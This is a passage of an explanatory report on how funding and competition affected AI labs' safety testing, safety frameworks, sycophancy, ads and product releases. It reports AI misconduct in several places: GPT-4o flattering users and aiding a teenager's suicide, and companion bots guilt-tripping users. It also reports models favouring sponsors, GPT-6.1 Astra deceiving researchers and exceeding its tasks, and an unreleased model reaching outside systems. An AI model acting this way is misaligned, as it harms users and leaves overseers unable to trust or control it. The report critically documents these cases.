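A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week but said this was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed for several weeks and arranged for human evaluators to be ready in different cities. It had also agreed with managers that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests showed anything alarming. The team member still described the timing as "squeezed" and said the team had decided not to work that way again.

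*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that testing lasted nine days and that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began on 14 May. The documented motive was therefore competition. OpenAI's next funding round closed in October, almost five months later, and neither newspaper linked the launch date to it.

When OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, it rated the model a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other categories. Its rules allowed the release of medium-risk models, so by the company's own assessment, the hurried testing did not lead it to release a model that its rules should have blocked. The tests did not measure GPT-4o's best-known fault, a tendency to flatter users that became much worse after an update in April 2025.

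### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing times from months to days. Its eight sources were employees and outside testers. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some had less than a week for testing, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The report concerned o3, which OpenAI released later that month.

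One tester called the change reckless. Another told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) repeats this detail. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester also mentioned customer demand. OpenAI had announced its $40 billion funding round less than two weeks before the report, so it did not need o3 to attract those investors, although much of the money was still to come.

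OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the newspaper's report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework.

The comparison with GPT-4 is also less clear because members of the public were using a version of the model before its official launch. OpenAI spent about six months on GPT-4's safety before releasing it in March 2023, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on a version of it in February, about five weeks earlier.

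### Safety reports that came after the product

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and offered it to free users four days later. It did not publish a model card until 16 April, more than two weeks after free users gained access. Google said it had already tested the model for safety and normally published cards when a model left the experimental stage. Outside experts objected that the card contained little detail.

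Google had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that it would be open about its safety testing. It did not mention investors when it explained why its safety documentation was late, and Alphabet had no funding round to prepare for. Late documentation prevents outsiders from checking the testing before the public starts using a model, but it does not prove that the testing itself was late or poor.

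Other labs have also released models before publishing their safety documentation. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after releasing the model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, but they were not neutral because they worked for its competitors. xAI had raised $10 billion shortly before the launch, so the launch could not have helped it raise that money.

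### What outside testers got in 2026

Labs have since replaced all of these models. The best comparison of more recent testing is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The institute surveyed the companies and examined their published documents.

| Lab and model | Outside testers before release | Longest access | Publication of results |
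|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | More than two weeks, at most three | OpenAI must approve results from before the release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | More than two weeks, at most three | Google publishes its own summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
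| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None stated | Not stated | Not stated |

These times are the longest any tester had, so others may have had much less. They are longer than the few days reported in 2025 but far shorter than GPT-4's six months. They also cover only outside testers, while the reports about GPT-4o and o3 included OpenAI's own staff, so they do not prove that OpenAI has reversed the trend.

OpenAI gave some testers a version of GPT-5.5 without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and let those who needed it read the model's reasoning. Google switched off its safety filters for testers but did not report giving them a version of Gemini without that training. Both companies limited how many questions testers could ask.

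Outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after OpenAI's staff had begun using the model widely. A test at that stage can still protect the public, but it comes too late to guard against the model misbehaving inside the company. Google made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and did not mention them in the model card.

Outside testing has some problems that more money for the labs would not solve. METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its survey does not cover models released later that year.

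### Why testing time is hard to interpret

People who leak information about testing are usually unhappy with it, since those who think it was adequate have little reason to contact a reporter. Even insiders may not know the whole story. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed". Companies have an incentive to present their testing as adequate because they want customers and investors to trust their products. The report on GPT-4o is unusually strong evidence because the critics and OpenAI agreed on how long the tests took and disagreed only about whether that was enough.

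A long test can also miss an obvious problem. Microsoft tested its chatbot for months, but the public found serious faults within days because people had longer conversations with it than Microsoft expected. A few days of testing long conversations might have been more useful than more months of testing short ones.

Automation makes some tests much faster. If a person needs three minutes to ask a model a dangerous question and judge the answer, 10,000 questions would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. A hundred automated testers working at the same speed would finish in five hours. OpenAI's revised framework combines automated tests with in-depth expert reviews, according to The Decoder.

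But automated testing works best when the lab already knows what to look for. Testers reportedly took two months to find some dangerous abilities in GPT-4, which suggests that people still need time to explore a new model.

Some questions also take a long time to answer by any method. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. None of the companies in the index ran such a controlled trial, comparing people with and without AI help, on the flagship models that the institute examined. A lab that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for a year-long study of each one.

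Frequent testing can make each test less thorough. In 2024, Anthropic began requiring full assessments every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had forced staff to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. Tests may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning, one of the main ways to detect misbehaviour, is becoming less effective (Fortune, 2026).

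### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

A safety framework sets out what a lab will do if a test finds a danger, however long the test took, so it should make testing times less important. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, days after the report about shorter tests. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

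OpenAI set four conditions for using this clause:

- It must confirm that the risks in the industry have really changed.
- It must announce the adjustment publicly.
- It must conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to changes in the industry. Its conditions rule out simply copying the least careful lab, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The same revision made testing for disinformation voluntary, according to Fortune (2025). Persuasion, a closely related danger, was the only category in which GPT-4o had been rated above low risk.

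Neither version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was designed to catch most of the harm a consumer chatbot might do. The framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one teenager could therefore pass every test in the framework. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms.

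Critics also doubt that OpenAI always follows its own rules. In July 2026, experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might not have properly applied the safeguards its framework requires when staff widely use a high-risk model. The magazine had reported a similar accusation in February.

OpenAI's safety rules may become stricter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its safety framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of that type, and in September it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of poor safety results.

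### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 framework went further than OpenAI's. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The promise did not depend on what other labs did.

Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026 and gave three main reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, since even security experts did not know how to protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

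In its new policy, Anthropic adds the argument that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, the labs with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay very capable models in some cases. The last row of the table follows from what the policy omits.

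| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has the lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
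| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last case is the most likely one in a close race with many competitors, and the one where an unconditional promise would have made the most difference. In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some circumstances. These reports make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing but do not require it to stop.

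Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the change a "strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

The timing partly supports her view, because Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month and filed a draft prospectus in June. An unconditional promise to stop work would also have worried buyers of its shares. But no published document shows that an investor asked for the change. In the same week, Anthropic lost a contract because it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop restrictions on military use of its models. If it had only wanted to look commercially attractive, it would probably have accepted.

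Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It introduced public safety goals partly to protect that work from such pressure, but it can change the goals and does not treat them as firm commitments.

### Four companies, one direction

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others objected that if every lab may relax its rules when another does, all can end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted.

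Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, listed holding back a model as a possible response if safeguards were not ready. Later versions argue that one company's precautions benefit society much less unless the rest of the industry adopts them. Hassabis has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. The reviewers did not give a reason for Meta's change.

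Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI fell from a D to an F. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to release decisions, so xAI had made few commitments that it could weaken.

The grades reflect the views of a particular group. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the institute's summary that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes beyond the companies' written policies, since Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases and OpenAI may not relax its safeguards if this would meaningfully increase the risk of severe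 harm. The finding about pause promises depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

OpenAI and Anthropic were raising tens of billions of dollars from investors when they changed their rules, while Google and Meta could draw on advertising profits. If the need to raise money were the main cause, Google and Meta should have found it easier to keep their promises. All four companies were competing with one another, and three have publicly cited other developers' behaviour as a reason for making their commitments conditional.

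## Has the search for revenue changed how chatbots treat their users?

A chatbot's tendency to flatter people or keep them talking depends on how a lab trains its model and which version it releases. Safety frameworks have little bearing on this behavior. A lab that relies on subscriptions or advertising has a financial reason to release the version people use most.

OpenAI did not track ChatGPT use closely at first. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who now runs the product, hired an audience measurement company to count its hourly, daily, weekly and monthly users. He recalled that some colleagues asked why this would matter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

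### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users instead of telling them what was accurate or good for them. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

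The fault came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and software scores them on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please. The software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more common. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. Giving more weight to users' ratings can therefore train a model to flatter, even if nobody at the lab wants that.

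OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave each training signal, but it concluded that its changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People press thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, before they know whether the advice was good.

OpenAI tried several versions on small groups of users, a standard practice called A/B testing. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and four employees said users were also more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

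The employees' account differs from OpenAI's in two ways. OpenAI wrote that it launched the update because the people who tried it liked it, and mentioned usage only as one of the things such tests measure. It also wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees recalled that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a launch, though Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

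OpenAI began withdrawing HH within days and went back to its version from late March. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic, but it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

Ordinary product testing is enough to explain the April update. Consumer software companies routinely run A/B tests, even those that have never needed outside money. OpenAI had announced its $40 billion funding round before the update, but the need for growth may still have made managers more willing to trust the usage figures over their own specialists.

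### Users prefer the flatterer

Sycophancy was also common before chatbots had to earn much money. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found it in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They also found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own views in the human ratings that labs use in training.

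*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) measured how sycophancy affects users. The study first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

The researchers then ran three experiments with about 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After a single conversation with a flattering version, participants were more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again.

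A lab that follows only its users' preferences will therefore tend to produce a chatbot that flatters them. If the lab corrects this, people may use the chatbot less, which is harder to accept for a lab that depends on returning customers.

### Deaths, lawsuits and heavy users

*The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's analysis of a sample of conversations found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. It also found signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot in 0.15%, or 1.2 million. The two groups may overlap. None of these figures measures how many people would have become ill without ChatGPT.

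Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and helped him with the method. His parents sued OpenAI that August. By November the company faced five wrongful-death suits.

The family alleges that OpenAI caused Adam's death by designing ChatGPT to foster dependence, and that it weakened its rules on suicide to keep people talking. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help and he got around its safeguards. It has acknowledged that those safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission is evidence that the product had a fault, but not that OpenAI accepted the fault to increase revenue.

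The 25 April update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because he died two weeks before OpenAI released it. But the March version was already in use by then, and OpenAI returned to it after withdrawing the April update.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already studied the emotional effects of chatbots. In one experiment, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst outcomes on average, although the researchers had expected the humanlike voice to matter.

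A second study combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with an analysis of conversations. Most people treated ChatGPT as a tool, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. In both studies, concern centred on the 10% of users who spent the most time with the chatbot, and heavy use went with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less socialising. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so some people may have used the chatbot more because they were already lonely. Even so, the result gives labs reason not to treat more use as proof that a product is good for people.

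### A safer model and a growth target

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users hated the change. Some called GPT-5 "the lobotomization of GPT-4o" and accused OpenAI of "psychological paternalism", according to Axios' *What's keeping Altman up at night* (2025). Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers.

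That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* attributes OpenAI's approach largely to the revenue growth it needed to support a valuation of about $500 billion. But according to four employees who described his message, Turley cited "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen".

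*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that in his "code red" memo of December 2025, Altman called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including the kind of one-click feedback that had contributed to the April failure. A lab can use such feedback safely if it also tests for flattery, which OpenAI had begun to do by then. Still, the memo shows that OpenAI returned to using this feedback when it feared losing users.

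OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, despite protests from people attached to it. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so the decision put little revenue at risk.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. The company announced a US test on 16 January 2026 and began it on 9 February. Adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, could see labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, while more expensive plans remained free of them. OpenAI set these rules:

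- Advertisers cannot influence answers or see conversations.
- Ads do not appear to users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics.
- Users can turn off personalised ads.
- OpenAI does not design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend in it.

The last rule may be the hardest to keep, because longer conversations give OpenAI more places to put an ad. The rule is also in some tension with the target for daily users, although a lab can try to attract more people without making each of them stay longer.

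The business grew quickly, and OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers by late March.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the test began. She wrote in *The New York Times* that she did not consider advertising immoral and expected the first ads to follow the rules. She worried that a growing advertising business would give OpenAI strong incentives to break them later. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had no other agenda, and she feared that advertisers could eventually exploit what they had shared.

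*GenAI Advertising* (Tang et al., 2024) shows how ads could alter a chatbot's answers if a lab allowed it. In the study, 179 people used a chatbot that worked personalised product promotions into its replies. They struggled to notice the ads and even preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. A/B tests like those OpenAI used for GPT-4o might therefore fail to detect that ads were altering answers.

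In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions that set a company's interests against the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of trials. When the user had already chosen another product, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored option in 94% of trials. But the researchers had told the models about the sponsors, and OpenAI says it keeps advertising separate from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers. The experiments therefore do not show that ads have changed those answers.

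The need for revenue explains advertising more easily than it explains sycophancy. Users rarely ask for ads, and competition gave OpenAI a reason to avoid them, since Anthropic mocked the idea in commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl. Hassabis, whose company relies on advertising, said he was surprised that OpenAI had turned to ads so early and suggested it might need the money. Altman said ads let people who cannot pay use better models, which is also an argument about covering costs.

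In August 2025, Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, and that the money would help pay for expensive chips.

### Companions and the abandoned adult mode

OpenAI first encountered the problem of sexual chatbots through a customer, the companion app Replika, which used its technology in 2020. Many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots. When the app began charging for erotic messages, some of them wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

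Companion apps have a strong incentive to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly four in ten, the chatbot used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that it had something more to tell them. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so they are not inevitable in companion chatbots.

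In August 2025 Altman gave ChatGPT's lack of a "sexbot avatar" as an example of OpenAI giving up growth for the good of its users. Two months later he announced that verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. He defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). His stated reason was adults' freedom to choose, but the announcement came in the same month as Turley's growth target.

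OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Its advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, and one warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's age-estimation system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

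Investors also objected to adult content. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that a scandal over sexual images made by Grok had "spooked" them. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Shelves ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Indefinitely Ahead of Potential IPO* adds that they saw little commercial benefit to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Microsoft had already ruled out erotica in its own chatbots.

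Here investors wanted OpenAI to hold back a consumer feature. Staff and advisers wanted the same, and a faulty age check was another reason for delay, so it is impossible to say whether the investors' objections were decisive. Managers would have had an extra reason to listen to investors because OpenAI's $122 billion funding round closed less than a week later.

### Grok's sexual images

xAI chose the opposite course. In the spring of 2025 it asked staff to accept in writing that their work would involve sexual and other explicit content. Soon afterwards Musk began spending much more time at its offices and pressing employees to increase use of Grok, which lagged behind ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings, as The Independent recounts.

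The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk championed a new measure, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI then released sexualised companion characters, loosened its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. The report relies largely on anonymous former employees, but there were more than half a dozen of them, and the newspaper also had leaked documents.

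Two of Grok's features became especially controversial. "Spicy" mode generates sexual images and videos, while "Unhinged" mode gives the voice assistant a combative personality. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025) summarises a *Business Insider* investigation, based on interviews with more than 30 current and former workers, which found that xAI had built such modes into Grok. Two former employees later told The Information that sexual material accounted for more than half of Grok's traffic, according to Herald Business. Even xAI's coding model received requests for sexual material, apparently because it was cheaper to use.

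In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. It found that within days the total had exceeded the collections of such images on other websites.

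Tools for making fake nudes already existed, but Grok offered one for free on a large social network, where users only had to type a short request. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics said this turned abuse into a premium service. In mid-January, xAI announced measures to block sexualised images of real people. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

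The curbs did not fully work. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) recounts that in February, reporters found Grok still produced sexualised pictures of people even when told the subjects had not consented. NBC News found more such pictures in April. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, Ireland, Canada, Brazil and California opened investigations. In April, Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors.

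If the aim was to attract users, it worked only briefly. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited by *The Washington Post*. The publicity may explain part of that increase. By June, SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) was warning investors of "intense competition for user attention" and of periods when downloads and activity had fallen.

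### What the scandal cost SpaceX

SpaceX had to describe these risks when it went public. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* quotes the company's warning that the Spicy and Unhinged modes could lead to "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", among other harms. SpaceX also told investors that it might lose access to some markets, as had happened before.

Zeff and Dave (2026) report in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025. The money was for all of the company's legal disputes, and complaints about Grok's images might account for only some of it. The sum is about a sixth of the revenue of SpaceX's AI business that year.

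Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) reports that the reserve had fallen to a little over $350 million by August. That figure also covers privacy and patent cases. The drop does not show that the Grok cases had become less serious, because a company can reduce such a reserve by paying claims or by lowering its estimate of what it will owe. Economía Digital's *Musk provisiona 354 millones en SpaceX por litigios con X y Grok* (2026) reports that SpaceX intends to defend itself vigorously.

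The scandal did not stop the company from raising money. xAI announced its $20 billion funding round on 6 January, while Grok was still producing the images, though the investors had probably committed earlier. Four weeks later SpaceX bought xAI at a higher valuation.

Musk's own ambitions explain Grok's design at least as well as funding does. xAI was losing billions of dollars and needed to show investors that people used its chatbot. But the employees' accounts centre on Musk's determination to catch up with ChatGPT, and he had long promoted Grok as less restrained than its rivals. OpenAI also needed growth, but its investors treated sexual content as a liability.

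### Labs that depend less on consumers

Consumer revenue does not seem to be the main cause of sycophancy, because Anthropic depends on it less than OpenAI does and its models have a similar problem. When the two labs tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3. Its own Claude Opus 4 was among those that sometimes validated the delusions of simulated users. Both labs train models on people's preferences, which explains the similarity better than their finances do.

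People also confide in both Claude and ChatGPT. In 2025 Anthropic classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional support, advice or companionship. A study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and academic economists classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection. The categories differ, so the figures don't show that Claude's users confide more often, but they suggest that ChatGPT's greater share of reported harm may be largely due to its far larger audience.

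Google DeepMind does not need investors to pay for Gemini, but Google faces a similar accusation. In March 2026 the father of a Florida man sued the company, alleging that Gemini had drawn his son into a fatal delusion. Google replied that the chatbot had told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. Whatever the court decides, having a rich parent company does not by itself prevent the kind of conversation that OpenAI's critics blame on its need for growth.

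The labs differ more clearly on advertising. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, arguing that ads would create an incentive to steer conversations towards whatever could be sold. It could do without ad revenue because businesses and subscribers already paid for Claude. Anthropic did allow for a change of policy, saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

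## When have labs delayed or limited products, and how did investors respond?

Anthropic gave up a possible source of income when it ruled out advertising in Claude. Labs have also given up sales by holding back finished models or restricting how a customer could use them. Investors have rarely commented on these decisions in public, so most of the evidence about their reaction comes from leaks and later funding rounds.

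### The unreleased chatbots of 2022

Google researchers built a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives turned down requests to release the technology because it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. In December 2022, Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers from a chatbot would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's.

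Two of LaMDA's main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 because of the delay and founded Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring both developers back. But Character.AI's history supports Google's earlier caution. Families sued Character.AI and Google over harm to teenagers, including the death of a 14-year-old, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

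Investors had little chance to react to Google's delay. They sold Alphabet shares in February 2023 because of an error in an advertisement for Bard, so we cannot infer from the sale whether they would have welcomed an earlier launch. The delay did not shut Google out of the market, since Gemini now has a billion monthly users.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it did not want to speed up the development of more capable AI. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Dario Amodei later told *TIME* that waiting was probably right but not clearly so.

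Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have lost it many potential users. ChatGPT now has about seven times as many US users as Claude, though OpenAI might have won that lead anyway because it had more staff and Microsoft's backing. The delay did not put off Anthropic's investors. The company had raised $580 million in April 2022, largely from people who shared its worries about AI, and Google bought its first stake before Claude went on sale.

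### Restricted access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic did not offer it to the public because criminals could have used it to break into computers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their own systems first. It promised up to $100 million of free use.

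Anthropic gave up subscriptions and business sales by restricting Mythos, but probably lost less than it seems. It was short of computing power and could not have served Mythos widely without taking capacity from its other models. After the free use ran out, it charged five times the price of its best public model. The restriction also brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity and a reason to work closely with some of the world's largest software buyers. The State of AI, a news site, describes the model and its limited release as part of an effort to court Washington.

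Google and Amazon made their large investment offers later that month. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Investors evidently did not see the restricted release as a serious problem, but the company's rapid revenue growth is enough to explain their enthusiasm.

Anthropic has kept restricting its Mythos models while selling others widely. In November it announced Claude Mythos 5.2 together with Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use. A lab that divides its products this way can hold back a dangerous ability without giving up the revenue from a new model.

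### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*. The company had planned to launch it in October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers, ignored instructions and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks.

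This is one of the best counterexamples to the claim that labs release whatever they can before a funding round, because OpenAI was asking investors for $30 billion that month. It expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, and a successful launch could have supported the valuation it wanted.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it would have a year earlier, because the company already had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only a week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. It released an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If GPT-6.1 would have added 10% to OpenAI's revenue, a one-month delay would have cost about $330 million at the third-quarter rate, compared with an adjusted operating loss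 of $10.9 billion for that quarter.

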